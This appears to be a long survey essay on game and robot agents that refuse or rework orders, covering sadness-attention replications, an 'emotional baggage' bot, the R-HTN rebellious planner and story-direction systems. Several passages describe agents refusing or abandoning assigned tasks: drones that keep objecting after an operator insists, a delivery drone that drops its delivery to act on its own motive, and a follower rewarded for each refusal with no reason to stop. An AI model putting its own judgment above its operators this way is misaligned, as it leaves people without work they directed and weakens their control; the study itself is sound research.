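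The most direct test of sadness came after the design. In *The effect of sadness on global-local processing*, von Mühlenen, Bellaera and colleagues (2018) listed nine earlier studies. Four had found that sadness narrows attention, four had found no effect, and the 2010 experiment had found that sadness broadens it. They then repeated the 2010 experiment with the same sad pictures and 76 people in Britain and India. In a second experiment, with 75 people, half the participants instead watched a sad video of clips from road-safety advertisements. Most of the clips showed car accidents, so the experiment is roughly comparable to giving a bot a memory of a collision.

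Sadness made no significant difference to reaction times in either experiment. People responded 28 milliseconds faster to large letters than to small ones after sad pictures and 47 milliseconds faster after neutral pictures, but the gap between these two figures was well within chance. Error rates did show a small effect in both experiments, but it was the opposite of what the 2015 design assumes, because sad people did relatively better with the large letters. Von Mühlenen and colleagues caution that the error rates are based on only eight trials per condition.

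Two later papers also failed to reproduce the dessert study's result. De Luca, Verschoor and Hommel (2023), in *No Correlation Between Mood or Motivation and the Processing*, ran four online experiments with a total of 320 people, and none reproduced it. They also asked participants about their mood beforehand, and in almost every comparison it had no relation to how broadly people attended. Goodhew, Denniston and colleagues (2025), in *A registered conceptual replication and extension of Gable and Harmon-Jones (2008)*, fixed their methods and analysis in advance and used new pictures. Their 204 participants found the desserts more pleasant and more tempting than the rocks, but attended just as broadly after seeing either. This experiment did not make anyone feel sad, so it is less relevant to the third scenario than the car accidents are.

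A more flexible theory was available when Coman and colleagues wrote. In *Does Emotion Directly Tune the Scope of Attention?* (2013), Huntsinger proposed that feelings only influence whether people keep to their currently dominant way of looking. A good mood encourages them to keep to it and a bad mood to abandon it. The third scenario could then still work, because a bot that normally looks at the whole would turn to details when sad. But one that normally looks at details would turn to the whole, so the designers would have to replace their fixed rule. The 2018 results are hard to reconcile with this theory too, because the participants favored the large letters and sadness should have moved them toward the small ones.

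It is therefore doubtful that sad people switch from global to local perception. That matters less for a character than for a model of the mind. Audiences are used to grieving characters who stare at a teacup while someone talks to them, so they may accept a sad bot that stares at a traffic cone. A designer could keep the switch as a storytelling convention, as long as viewers understand it. Finding out whether they do would take an audience test like the one with the meemos.

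### Emotional baggage

In the scenarios, the bot already has a feeling about the box. A more humanlike bot would produce its own emotions. Coman and colleagues thought this would require a model of the bot's personality (such as that it doesn't scare easily), general rules about how people react to things (such as that gruesome scenes are shocking), or both. They wanted to avoid writing all of this, so they proposed that users tell the bot what to feel.

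Users of eBotworks could already type "Go here" and click on a point on the map. Under the proposal, they could also type "sad" when the bot is facing a scene with a box in it, and the bot would store a snapshot of the scene together with sadness. If the user clicked on the box first, the bot would attach the sadness to the box alone. The proposal includes this option because strong memories often attach to something incidental. Coman and colleagues give the example of a cup on a nearby table during a bad argument, which may later be upsetting even in a different room where nobody is arguing.

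They call the feelings that a bot collects in this way its "emotional baggage". Different users would produce different bots, either because their own personalities show in what they type or because they are playing a role. Without writing any code, one user might create a nervous bot that dislikes half the objects on the map, and another a cheerful bot that minds none of them. Each word the user types also helps determine what the bot will later refuse to do.

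*Emotional Memory and Adaptive Personalities* (Francis, Mehta and Ram, 2010) describes an earlier robot that learned its feelings about people from experience instead of having them typed in. The robot pet, PEPE, was a joint project of Georgia Tech and the Yamaha Motor Corporation. It had a touch sensor on its head for petting and another on its rear for "kicks". When its emotional state changed sharply, it stored the situation as a case and adjusted its feelings about whatever was in view. Before the researchers added this memory, PEPE behaved like a machine with one button for "play" and one for "run away". Afterwards, it approached people who had petted it and avoided people who had kicked it, although its designers had not written any new behaviors. It told people apart by their colored T-shirts because its face recognition wasn't finished. The project was canceled after a very small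 set of trials, so the researchers don't know how PEPE would have behaved over months in a household.

PEPE could learn from a kick because its designers had given it a concern with avoiding pain. Similarly, the meemo's memory of the trap is sad because its rules count a friend's death as bad. In both systems, emotional memories follow from existing motives. The 2015 design reverses this order. The bot has no underlying concern that makes it sad about the box, so the stored emotion has to serve as a motive by itself.

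This saves a lot of design work, but it limits how the bot can respond to anything new. PEPE has a reason to avoid a stranger who has kicked it, whereas a bot with emotional baggage responds emotionally to an object only if it looks like something a user has labelled. Coman and colleagues suggest that users might one day label the meaning of a scene, such as "a quarrel", and attach stress to that. A bot that found every quarrel stressful, regardless of the people or objects involved, would have something much closer to a lasting concern. But the program would first have to recognize a quarrel, which is hard to do from a list of the objects in the room.

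Unlike the knight, who can tell the player that the amulet is keeping a child alive, the bot also can't give much of a reason for refusing. Coman and colleagues planned for it to print console messages reporting its mood and the objects it is concentrating on, to give users some insight into its motives. In the third scenario, the user would learn that the bot is looking at some orange cones and feels sad, but probably still wouldn't understand why it won't go where they sent it.

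## What a character does with a player's order it will not carry out

The sad bot can respond to a conflict only by refusing to drive on. This leaves many good orders undone, because a character often objects to just one part of what it has to do. Suppose a player sends a cowardly companion across a field to collect some gold, and a monster is standing halfway. The companion doesn't object to collecting the gold, but it is afraid of the monster, which it could walk around.

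Muñoz-Avila and colleagues designed their 2026 algorithm, R-HTN, to look for a way around a conflict before giving up. They compared it with an agent that always obeys and one that stops at the first conflict.

### Turning an order into steps

The "R" stands for "rebellious" and HTN for hierarchical task network planning. The planner keeps a list of tasks and works on the first one. If that task takes more than one action, the planner looks for a *method*, a rule for splitting the task, and replaces it on the list with the smaller tasks.

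Moving across a grid takes two methods. When the gold is at least two cells away, the first method replaces *reach(gold)* with one step toward the gold, followed by *reach(gold)* again. When the gold is in the next cell, the second method replaces *reach(gold)* with the last step. A companion that starts four cells below the gold therefore gets the list (*up*, *reach(gold)*). After moving up, it splits the remaining *reach(gold)* again from its new cell.

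Yuan, Munoz-Avila and colleagues (2022) distinguish tasks from goals in *Task Modifiers for HTN Planning and Acting*. A goal is a state of the world, such as having the gold. A task is an activity, such as "Look for mines near here", and its methods define what doing it involves. Tasks suit games because players tell characters to guard, follow and search as well as to fetch things.

R-HTN builds on SHOP, a planner from 1999 that works out a whole plan before anyone acts on it. Such a plan may become useless partway through if the monsters move. Yuan and colleagues had already changed SHOP so that the agent carries out each action as soon as it reaches the front of the task list, observes the result, and may then rewrite the rest of the list. They tested this in a naval simulation where a pirate lays mines in the path of ten transport ships. The agent patrols at random until it finds a mine,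 then adds a search of the surrounding cells ahead of its patrol. If it suspects a boat of being the pirate, it puts following that boat first. More ships survived with this agent than with no agent or with one that inserted tasks at random.

With a planner like this, a character handles an order by editing its list. It can replace the next step, put something more urgent ahead of the order, or delete the order. The 2022 agent edits its list in response to events in the world, while an R-HTN agent also does so because of what it is unwilling to do.

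### Checks before every action

Each built-in directive δ checks whether a state contains something forbidden. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe the state as a collection of facts, such as "agent 5 is in cell (10, 11)" and "red zone 7, which is two cells wide, is at (10, 11)". Agents should avoid red zones, so the directive about zone 7 returns true given these two facts.

To immediate and projected discrepancies, the researchers add a third type, which involves a repair:

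| Type of discrepancy | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | δ(*s*) = true | The agent is in a red zone |
| Projected | δ(πₙ(*s*)) = true | The agent's next *n* actions would take it into one |
| Adaptive | δ(π′ₙ(*s*)) = false and π′(*s*) ⊨ *g* | The agent has a repaired plan that avoids the zone and still reaches its goal |

Here π′ is the repaired plan, *g* is the goal the user has set, and ⊨ means that the goal is true in the state the repaired plan leads to. "Adaptive discrepancy" is an odd name, because it describes a way to resolve a discrepancy. The repaired plan has to be free of violations after each of the next *n* actions. Otherwise it could pass through a red zone.

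R-HTN looks one action ahead, so *n* is 1. It works as follows:

1. *Find the next action.* The planner splits the first task on the list until a single action is at the front. If the agent can't perform that action in the present state, the planner tries another method.
2. *Check the present state.* The agent tests it against every directive. If it violates one, the agent repairs the task list.
3. *Check the next state.* If the present state is acceptable, the agent calculates the state that the action should lead to and tests that one too. Again, it repairs the list if it finds a violation.
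4. *Start again or act.* If the repair has changed the list, the agent returns to the first step with the new list, without having moved. Otherwise it carries out the action, observes what actually happened, and continues with the rest of the list.

A repaired list goes through the same checks, so the agent won't avoid one forbidden state by stepping into another. The algorithm doesn't include the repairs themselves, so designers have to write two repair procedures for each game, one for an agent already in a forbidden state and one for an agent about to enter one. A character that walks around a monster and a character that offers it a bribe could run the same algorithm with different procedures.

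### A repair on the grid

In the researchers' own repair procedure, the agent first collects the set *A*(*s*) of other actions it could take without violating a directive. It then picks the one that leaves it closest to its destination *g*:

*a* = arg min dist(*a*(*s*), *g*), over all *a* in *A*(*s*)

The distance is the Manhattan distance, |*x*₁ − *x*₂| + |*y*₁ − *y*₂|, which is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between two cells.

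Suppose a drone is at (6, 4) and has to reach (4, 9). The first coordinate counts columns from the left and the second counts rows from the top, so moving down adds 1 to the second. The drone's task list is (*down*, *reach(4, 9)*), but a red zone covers the four cells (6, 5), (7, 5), (6, 6) and (7, 6). Moving down would take the drone into it. It has three alternatives:

| Action | New cell | Distance to (4, 9) |
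|---|---|---|
| Up | (6, 3) | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Left | (5, 4) | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Right | (7, 4) | 3 + 5 = 8 |

The drone replaces *down* with *left*, and from (5, 4) the way down is clear. It had to move two columns left anyway, so the trip still takes seven steps.

The rule can fail when the destination is straight behind the zone. If the drone has to reach (6, 9) instead, all three alternatives leave it six steps away, and the rule has no way to break the tie. If it goes left and then down, it gets around the zone in seven steps instead of five. If it goes right, it is still above the zone, and its best safe step is back to where it started. A drone that always goes right in a tie will move back and forth between these two cells until the zone moves or its energy runs out. A planner that chose a complete route and kept to it would avoid this, but it would have to choose a new route whenever a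 zone moved onto the old one.

In the experiments, the researchers left gaps between the red zones so that a drone could never be trapped. For other settings, they suggest allowing only actions that begin a feasible route to the goal. If no such action exists, the agent stops.

### Five drones and a coward

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested three agents that use the same planner and differ only in how they handle directives. The Compliant agent ignores them. The Nonadaptive agent abandons its task and waits for a new order when the next step would violate a directive, while the Adaptive agent repairs its task list.

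The first experiment concerned safety. The researchers cite earlier work in which people controlling several drones at once often failed to reroute them around airspace that had unexpectedly become restricted. Their own simulation uses a grid of 20 by 20 cells with ten red zones, each two cells by two. A simulated user sends five drones from the same starting cell to five different destinations. At each tick, a drone moves to a neighboring cell or stays where it is.

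The red zones can also relocate at every tick, though never onto a drone. The researchers varied the probability of this from 0 to 50% in steps of five percentage points, and ran 100 episodes for each agent at each setting, 3,300 in all. Each drone starts with 38 energy points, enough to fly the shortest route between any two cells. An ordinary step uses one point, while a step into, out of or within a red zone uses 20.

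| Agent | Destinations reached, out of 5 | Penalty points | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 2 to 3 | 140 to 160 | 4 to 6 |
| Nonadaptive | 2 to 2.5 | Fewest of the three | 0 |
| Adaptive | 4 to 4.5 | About half as many as Compliant | 0 |

The figures are averages per episode, and the ranges cover the different relocation probabilities. The Adaptive drones missed some destinations because a red zone had landed there, and others because the drones ran out of points on the detour. The Nonadaptive drones used the least energy because they often gave up early.

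The gap between the Adaptive and Compliant drones depends heavily on how many points a step in a red zone takes. A drone that enters a zone loses 20 points and has at most 18 left, too few for another such step. A Compliant drone therefore rarely gets past the first zone it meets, unless the zone moves away in time. If a step in a red zone took two points instead of 20, Compliant drones would probably reach most of their destinations, and the Adaptive drones would have little or no lead.

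The zero violations were almost inevitable because the drones check the next cell before every move, their moves always turn out as predicted, and no zone can land on them. The result confirms that the program works as intended, but it doesn't show how well the approach would work if wind could blow a drone off course. Neither the Adaptive nor the Nonadaptive drones were ever in a red zone, so there was never anything for the check on the present state to detect.

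The second experiment turned the same grid into a game. The red zones became monsters, and the destinations became seven places with five gold coins each. The game had one character, whose only directive was never to share a cell with a monster. The simulated user sent it to one gold location, then to another once it had reached or given up on the first. The character also picked up any other gold it walked over, so it could collect up to 35 coins.

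A character that meets a monster has to fight it to the death. Both start with ten health points, and in each round one of them loses a point, with equal probability. A character that wins its first fight has about 3.5 points left on average. Even with four points, it has less than a 5% chance of beating a second monster.

The Compliant character died in more than half the episodes, and the other two never died. The Adaptive character, which the researchers call the "Coward", reached the most assigned locations and collected the most gold. The Compliant character reached slightly more locations than the Nonadaptive one and collected about as much gold.

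Cowardice is the best strategy in this game, so even a player who cares only about gold would want a coward. An honest companion is a harder test, because its honesty would sometimes cost the player money. In an earlier experiment, the characters' objections did interfere with the operator's goal. Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues (2018), in *The Ideal Rebellion*, simulated drones that sprayed weedkiller on invasive plants on an operator's orders. The spray also killed everything in the neighboring cells, so the drones objected if they saw an endangered plant there. They explained why, suggested other targets if they could, and sometimes persisted even when the operator insisted.

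In that experiment, the drones tended to leave an invasive plant standing for every endangered one they protected. Boggs and colleagues found that when operators rejected every objection, the share of invasive plants destroyed was about 60 percentage points higher than when operators accepted every one, and the share of endangered plants that survived was lower by about the same amount. The drones' persistence raised the mission score when endangered plants counted double, lowered it when invasive plants did, and made no difference when both counted equally. A similar test of R-HTN would give the character a motive that the score doesn't reward.

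### Stopping, going around and changing goals

In the Goal Lifecycle, a model Aha describes, an agent whose plan has run into trouble can carry on, repair the plan, make a new plan for the same goal, put the goal off, reformulate it or drop it. The Compliant agent always carries on, the Nonadaptive agent drops the goal, and the Adaptive agent repairs the plan. Coman and colleagues' earlier rebel agents could also form a new goal that protects their motivation.

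Stopping is the easiest response to program because the designers don't have to write any repairs, but the player has to find another way. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) analyzes this arrangement mathematically, using the example of a guide dog and its handler. A leader proposes an action, and a follower who can see the dangers either obeys or disobeys. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes and the leader proposes something else. The leader scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The follower scores 1 for blocking a harmful action, −1 for blocking a harmless one, and nothing for reaching the goal.

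Hornig and Mirsky conclude that the pair will reach the goal if there is a safe path to it and both play optimally. The leader keeps proposing actions, and the follower blocks only the harmful ones. But there may also be what they call a safety trap, a set of states from which no action reaches the goal and no harmless action leads out. The leader then goes on making proposals forever, and the follower scores a point each time it blocks a harmful one. A designer who rewards a character for each justified refusal should therefore expect it to have no incentive to end the argument.

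A player could guide a Nonadaptive character around a monster in the same way, by telling it to go left first. The simulated user in the R-HTN experiments named only destinations. If a person had given the orders, the Nonadaptive agents might have reached more of their destinations, but the player would have had to find the routes.

Repairing the plan suits a character that objects only to the method, like the knight whose first plan was burglary. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues present plan repair as the main difference between their Adaptive agent and its predecessors, which chose a new goal without first trying to repair the plan.

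However, a repair may be the wrong response when the conflict gives the character something more important to do. *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents*, by Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, imagines a delivery drone that comes across a serious car crash. The drone has a strong motivation to preserve life, so it abandons or suspends the delivery and airlifts the driver to a hospital. Afterwards it doesn't have enough fuel left to deliver the package. The crash did not make the delivery route unacceptable, so an agent that checked only whether its next step was allowed would have flown past. The designers of an R-HTN agent could come close to the same behavior with a directive that forbids any state in which an injured person is lying unattended nearby. The repair procedure would then put a rescue at the front of the task list. But the designers would have to think of this in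 advance, whereas a goal-driven autonomy (GDA) agent is supposed to generate such goals itself.

None of the three agents postpones a goal. If a monster is standing on the gold, the coward abandons the task, even though the monster may soon move. At a relocation probability of 50%, a monster stays in one place for two ticks on average, so waiting would often be the best response. At 5%, the average is 20 ticks, and at 0% the monster never leaves. A character that doesn't know the probability would need a limit on how long it waits, and that limit could be part of its personality too.

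### When does a detour count as refusal?

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues question their own example, noting that the directive to avoid red zones may need only constraint satisfaction, which means finding a plan that stays within fixed limits. If a programmer marked the red cells as walls, an ordinary route planner would take the drones around them, and nobody would call that rebellion.

They suggest that a drone would show rebellious behavior if it concluded that it had to fly through a red zone to avoid a crash. R-HTN cannot yet handle this case well. Suppose the drone has one directive against entering red zones and another against crashing, and every available action violates one or the other. The repair procedure finds no safe action, so the drone stops, which may well make it crash. The algorithm settles conflicts between directives arbitrarily, and the experiments never tested this because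 each used only one kind of directive. The first experiment had ten directives, but all of them were to stay out of a red zone.

The ordinary detours probably don't count as rebellion under Aha and Coman's definition, which covers objections to an assigned goal or course of action. The simulated user assigned the drones a destination but no route. The drones' users also want them to stay out of red zones and may be too busy to steer them, so a drone that goes around a zone does what its user would have told it to do.

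Dannenhauer and colleagues use "rebellion" more broadly. In another of their examples, the delivery drone considers it dangerous to fly over water and takes a slightly longer route around a lake. The operator doesn't know about this preference and expects a direct flight. Dannenhauer and colleagues count the detour as rebellion against the plan the operator wanted, even though the drone delivers the package and doesn't know it is rebelling. Whether the drone is rebelling therefore depends on what the operator knows. If the operator knew about the preference, they would expect the detour, and the same flight would not be rebellion.

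Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes a guide robot whose handler asks it to take the next turn. The turn itself is safe, but the robot recognizes that the route will lead to a crossing the handler can't manage, so it proposes another way to the same destination. Mirsky treats this as disobedience because the robot departs from the instruction to serve the handler's goal and safety. To the objection that a machine can't really disobey if its developers programmed it to, she replies that the robot disobeys its user, not its developers, so the user still experiences a refusal. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't matter to a player whether designers used a directive or a wall to make a cowardly companion refuse.

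Comparing a game character's behavior with what a Compliant one would have done helps show whether a motive caused it. Both would walk around a wall, but only the coward would walk around a monster, so only the detour around the monster shows a motive. Whether that detour is also a refusal depends on what the player asked for. If the player wanted only the gold, the detour just takes a few more seconds. If the player told the companion to go through the pass and kill whatever was there, a companion that comes back over the hills with the gold has refused half of the order. In the second experiment, the user asked only for gold, so the coward clearly refused only when a monster was standing on the gold.

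The player may not notice the motive. A companion that steps around a monster looks much like one that is good at finding routes, and R-HTN doesn't make it explain itself. The planner has the information for an explanation, since the task list shows what each step is for and the directive shows why the character replaced one. The companion could point at the monster and say it is taking the long way around. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave explanations to future work. They also had no human players or viewers. A program chose the destinations at random, and nobody judged whether the character meant to be a coward seemed like one.

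## How story systems handle directions that do not fit a character

When a companion refuses an order, a player may lose some gold, but an author can lose half a story. Suppose an author plans for the companion to steal a merchant's gold in the first act. In the second act, the merchant goes bankrupt, an innocent porter sits in jail and the companion has a guilty secret, all because of the theft. But the companion is honest and has no reason to steal, so the drama manager must either get it to steal somehow or do without most of the second act.

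The audience doesn't see a character refuse a story system's direction, just as it doesn't hear an actor argue with the director. If the companion refuses a direction, the player sees only someone sitting by the fire. Perhaps for this reason, most story systems hide or prevent the conflict, and few let the character refuse.

### Control and autonomy

*Versu* (Evans and Short, 2013) describes a spectrum of designs. In a "strong story" system, the drama manager makes all the decisions and the characters only carry them out. In a "strong autonomy" system, the characters act on their own preferences and know nothing of the author's aims.

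The argument for giving authors control is that good characters alone don't make a good plot. Riedl and Young (2010), in *Narrative Planning*, cite Tale-Spin, a 1976 program that generated fables by working out what each character would do next. If the characters' goals were badly chosen, the fables could be very short and oddly structured. Riedl and Young argue that a simulation picks each action using only what is relevant at that moment, whereas an author has to consider the whole story. Control matters even more in training, where a student has to meet certain situations in a certain order. Newer systems still have this problem. *Bonsai*, a paper about a tool for writing interactive stories with language models, reports that authors struggle to preserve their intent as players' choices and newly generated text pull the story in unpredictable directions.

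Evans and Short made the characters autonomous in Versu, a text-based drama whose episodes include a Regency comedy of manners. They wanted players to be able to replay an episode with different characters in its roles. In the earlier drama *Façade*, the designers had written much of the behavior for particular characters, so making cocktails, for example, was specific to a man called Trip. Evans and Short also wanted players to be able to learn the rules of the simulation and use them to plan, instead of having to guess what the designer wants. For example, a player who has learned that a companion won't steal can safely leave it alone with a merchant's gold. If the drama manager then made the companion steal, the player could no longer rely on what they had learned.

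Versu has a drama manager, but it rarely overrides a character. It usually makes suggestions or adjusts what the characters want. Each character scores the available actions by which of its desires they would satisfy. The poet Brown, who likes annoying upper-class men, gets 20 points for each one he annoys, so a remark that annoys three of them scores 60. In a system like this, a drama manager that needs a companion to steal could give it a craving for gold that outweighs its honesty. The companion would then be acting on its own desires, but the player could not know why those desires had changed.

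### Actors with an earpiece

Assanie (2002), in *Directable Synthetic Characters*, wanted characters to behave like improvising actors who wear an earpiece. A director in a control room watches the whole world through cameras and tells an actor what to bring about. The actor then has to find a natural-looking way of doing it. Assanie distinguishes several ways in which a direction can clash with what a character is like or is already doing:

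| Conflict | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specific inconsistency | Two goals cannot both hold, or a step toward one undoes something the other needs | The companion has to guard the front door, but the gold is upstairs |
| General inconsistency | The behavior doesn't fit the character's personality, role or emotions | An honest companion steals |
| Incoherency within a goal | The audience can't tell what the character is trying to do | The companion pulls up floorboards, and nobody knows that there is gold under them |
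| Incoherency between goals | The character changes goals, or fails to, for no evident reason | The companion stops in the middle of a song and goes upstairs |

Assanie's design is mainly about the last of these. It extends rule-based characters such as a bot for the shooting game *Quake*, which arranges its goals in a tree. Getting an item is part of collecting power-ups, for instance, and going to the next room is part of getting an item. The ordinary bot picks the best goal at each level of the tree and acts on it. The directable version first collects several reasonable goals from anywhere in the tree, which Assanie calls an "improvisation set". It then estimates how smoothly each would lead from its current activity to the one in the direction, using four measures of similarity:

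- how likely the character would have been to choose the goal anyway
- how close together the goals are in the tree
- how similar the physical actions are
- what the author has noted about each goal, such as the emotions it suits, how much the character values it and how close it is to completion.

If one of these goals makes a smoother transition than switching at once, the character pursues it first and then repeats the process.

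Suppose the companion is singing in the common room of an inn when it receives the direction to steal the gold. Going straight upstairs would look strange, so the companion could finish the song, go up to fetch its cloak and pass the merchant's open door on the way. Nobody would suspect a director, but the audience would still see an honest companion take the gold. The four measures only help the character choose a route to the theft, and the design has no step at which the character can refuse the direction.

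Assanie also recommends separating what a character can do from what it should do. In one example, a bot makes a rabid attack only on opponents it hates. The revised bot can attack anyone rabidly but prefers to do so to opponents it hates, which gives it more options when it has to improvise. The same change would turn an honest character's "never steals" into "would rather not steal". That helps a drama manager, because a strong enough reason can outweigh a preference, but it removes the protection that a built-in directive is meant to give.

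The paper reports no experiment, but Assanie planned one in which users would press a button whenever they thought someone was directing a character. He would then compare their guesses with a record of when the character had changed goals.

### A director that leaves the method to the character

*Believable Agents and Intelligent Story Adaptation for Interactive Storytelling* (Riedl and Stern, 2006) presents a working prototype that divides the job between a drama manager and its characters. The player is a US Army captain keeping the peace in a foreign marketplace. A merchant called Saleh accuses another merchant, Hassan, of luring away his customers. Saleh then complains to the captain about the troops, while Hassan is friendly. Later, Hassan slips away, returns with a hidden bomb and plants it at Saleh's place of business. The bomb is a dud, but it causes panic in the market.

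The drama manager, the Automated Story Director, gives each direction as a state of the world, such as "Hassan has the bomb", and the character Hassan chooses how to bring it about. The Director can also forbid states, such as the captain knowing that Hassan has the bomb. If the captain is nearby, Hassan may get a bystander to create a diversion, then leave while the captain is distracted.

Between directions, the merchants work, shop and run errands. Activities the Director assigns take priority over these everyday ones. Before Hassan starts on a direction, his program specifies what he will need, such as a certain place, object or emotional state. Any everyday activity that conflicts with these needs has to adapt or stop. If Hassan has to stop sweeping his store, he may remark that it is pretty clean and that the rest can wait until tomorrow. Riedl and Stern call such lines "glue".

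This makes the change of activity believable, but it doesn't give Hassan a reason to plant a bomb. The Director may ask a character to do something it wouldn't choose to do, such as making the captain distrust it, and the character adopts the goal anyway. Hassan can choose how to pursue the goal but can't refuse it.

The Director can, however, continue the story when a player disrupts the plot. It stores the story as a plan that records which events make later ones possible. Before play begins, it works out every way the player could break one of these links and prepares an alternative story for each. If the captain arrests Hassan before he has committed a crime, the authorities release him and the plot continues. If the captain finds the bomb on him, Hassan stays in custody and a conspirator incites a crowd to riot over the arrest. If the captain has the bomb disarmed, the conspirator plants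 another. The prototype has more than 1,000 paths, though most are minor variations.

The same method could handle a character's refusal. It makes little difference to the plot whether Hassan has no bomb because the captain took it or because Hassan refused to fetch it. Riedl and Stern didn't use the system this way, but because it stores alternatives, a drama manager need not depend on any one character's obedience.

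A character can also comply while showing reluctance. Evans and Short recall a very shy character in *The Sims 3* who was hosting a party when guests rang the bell. It was polite to answer the door, but he was shy enough to want to stay on the couch. The program could only make him do one or the other, when he should have answered it reluctantly. Showing this in 3D would have required animations for walking and opening doors reluctantly, while a text game only has to add an adverb.

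### Planning only what the characters want

The author's program can prevent this conflict by giving every character a reason for its actions before the story starts. Riedl and Young showed why an ordinary planner won't do this. In their example, a castle holds a king, a knight and a princess, and the author wants the king dead and the princess locked in a tower by the end. A planner may return a story in which the princess kills the king and then locks herself in. Every action is possible and the ending is right, but a reader will wonder why she killed him and why she locked herself in.

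Their solution separates the author's goal, which is the ending, from the goals of the characters, who may not want that ending at all. In an *intentional plan*, every deliberate action must serve a goal of the character who performs it. Only accidents, forces of nature and similar events are exempt. The planner keeps track of this with *intention frames*, which Riedl and Young call frames of commitment. A frame is written

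⟨S′, P, a, g, s_f⟩

where *P* is the whole plan, *a* is a character, *g* is that character's goal, *S′* is the set of steps the character takes to reach it, and *s_f* is the last of those steps. A frame has to meet these conditions:

1. Character *a* performs every step in *S′*.
2. The final step *s_f* makes *g* true, and the other steps in *S′* come before it.
3. Something earlier in the story, or in its starting situation, gives *a* a reason to want *g*. If it is an event, Riedl and Young call it the motivating step.
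4. Every step in *S′* contributes to the final one, either by making a later step possible or by motivating another character to help.

The fourth condition comes from Haslum (2014), in a research note also called *Narrative Planning*. Riedl and Young's program was already stricter than their written definition, which only requires the other steps to come earlier. Under that definition, a companion who juggled before stealing some gold could count as juggling in order to steal it.

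The companion's theft can show the difference between the two kinds of planner. Suppose the author wants a smuggler to gain control of a guard at the city gate. At the start, the merchant has the gold and the smuggler already wants to control the guard. An ordinary planner might return this plot:

| Step | What it requires | What it brings about |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The companion steals the gold | The merchant has the gold | The companion has the gold |
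| 2. The companion gives it to the smuggler | The companion has the gold | The smuggler has the gold |
| 3. The smuggler bribes the guard | The smuggler has the gold | The smuggler controls the guard |

Each step makes the next one possible and the last produces the ending, so the ordinary planner accepts the plot. An intentional planner accepts only the bribe, because that step belongs to a frame whose goal is control of the guard, which the smuggler has wanted from the start. The companion performs the first two steps, but nothing in the story gives it a reason to want the gold for itself or for the smuggler. Riedl and Young call such steps "orphans". If the planner can't find a frame for them, it has to go back and look for another plot.

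One way to repair the plot is to add an opening event in which the smuggler threatens to kill the companion's brother unless the companion brings him the gold. The companion now wants the smuggler to have the gold, and stealing it and handing it over form a frame with that goal. The threat belongs to the smuggler's frame because it gets him the gold he needs for the bribe. Riedl and Young work through a similar plot, in which a villain forces a hero to hand over the money for bribing the President.

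Their planner builds such stories backward from the ending. When it adds an action, it chooses one of the action's effects as the thing the character wanted, then must find a cause for that desire. This greatly increases the number of possibilities. For a short story loosely based on *Aladdin*, the program took about 12.3 hours and generated 1.86 million partial plans, even with hints about which goals were reasonable. Without the hints, it ran out of memory. Haslum later showed that an ordinary planner could solve the same kind of problem much faster if a program first rewrote the actions. For example, a knight's action "slay the monster" becomes "slay the monster because he wants it dead", which he can perform only if he already has that desire.

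The planner's characters also always had to get what they set out to get, so a villain could lose only after first succeeding. According to Ware and Young (2015), a later planner called Glaive can also handle plans that fail or that somebody else thwarts. Its stories could include a companion who sets out to steal the gold but finds the merchant awake.

A character can have a reason for an action and still be acting out of character. In Haslum's example, a king orders a knight to achieve something, and the order makes the knight intend it. In the *Aladdin* story, King Jafar orders Aladdin, who is loyal to him to the death, to fetch a magic lamp, and Aladdin kills a dragon to get it. If the designers let such orders work on anyone, the smuggler could simply order the companion to steal, and the planner would accept the theft without taking the companion's honesty into account. Riedl and Young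 kept some implausible motives out of their story with a hand-written scoring rule that steered the planner away from goals such as Jafar wanting Jasmine dead.

Shirvani and Ware (2019), in *On Automatically Motivating Story Characters*, proposed deriving more of these goals from personality. In their model, a character adopts another's goal with a probability equal to its agreeableness times its extraversion times the closeness of their relationship, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A companion with agreeableness 0.8 and extraversion 0.5 would adopt a close friend's goal (closeness 0.9) with probability 0.36 and would never adopt a stranger's (closeness 0). An author who needed the theft could therefore make a close friend of the companion want the gold. Shirvani and Ware had not yet tested the model.

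### Ruling out foolish choices

A character may have a reason for an action and still be foolish to take it. The companion whose brother is in danger might do better to warn the city watch. Siler, Fisher and Ware (2025), in *Pareto-Based Narrative Planning*, therefore compare each action with the alternatives. They give every character a utility function, which assigns a number to each state of the world according to how much the character likes it. They then define several relations between actions:

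- An action is *better* than another if it can lead to a higher utility than any the other can lead to.
- It is *safer* if it can rule out a lower utility than any the other can rule out.
- It *dominates* the other if it is better or safer, and the other is neither better nor safer than it.

A character will perform an action only if the action can improve its situation or prevent something worse, and no other action dominates that action. When judging what an action can lead to, the character considers only plans it believes are possible and in which everyone else involved would have a reason to act as the plan requires.

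Siler and colleagues developed the model for *Traffic Stop*, a virtual-reality simulation that trains police officers to calm tense situations. The player has pulled over a car. In one version, the passenger is armed and wants to kill the driver. In a simplified set of utilities, the driver's death is worth 1 to the passenger and being arrested is worth −1. If the passenger attacks at once, they expect to kill the driver but be arrested. If they wait until the driver is home, they can kill the driver without being arrested, so waiting dominates attacking at once. With an earlier model, a passenger who foresaw any way for the player to harm them would attack at the start, which would teach officers a bad lesson.

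Suppose the companion's utility is 2 if its brother is safe and it has stolen nothing, 1 if he is safe but it has stolen, 0 while he is under threat, and −2 if he dies. Stealing the gold can lead to a utility of 1, and warning the watch can lead to 2. Either would rule out the brother's death, assuming that the smuggler leaves once he has his money and that the watch arrests him if warned. Warning the watch therefore dominates stealing, so the planner removes a theft that Riedl and Young's planner would have accepted.

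The author can still have the companion steal by changing the situation. If the captain of the watch is the smuggler's cousin, warning him won't save anyone, and stealing is the best thing the companion can do. The companion's honesty still matters, since it would have chosen an honest option if there were one, and the audience can see why it steals.

*Traffic Stop* can change facts about the story world during play, as long as the player hasn't yet seen them. The program can leave open whether the driver has a protective order against somebody, and whether that person is the passenger. If the player arrests the passenger just for refusing to show identification, the program can then make the passenger innocent, so that a bad decision never turns out right by luck. *Steering Narrative Agents Through a Dynamic Cognitive Framework for Guided Emergent Storytelling* (Yang, Gross and Wampfler,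 2025) describes a system that also changes the world rather than directing the character. It looks for tensions between the world as a character wants it and the world as the character sees it, then changes the story world to increase them, which pushes the character toward the planned storyline.

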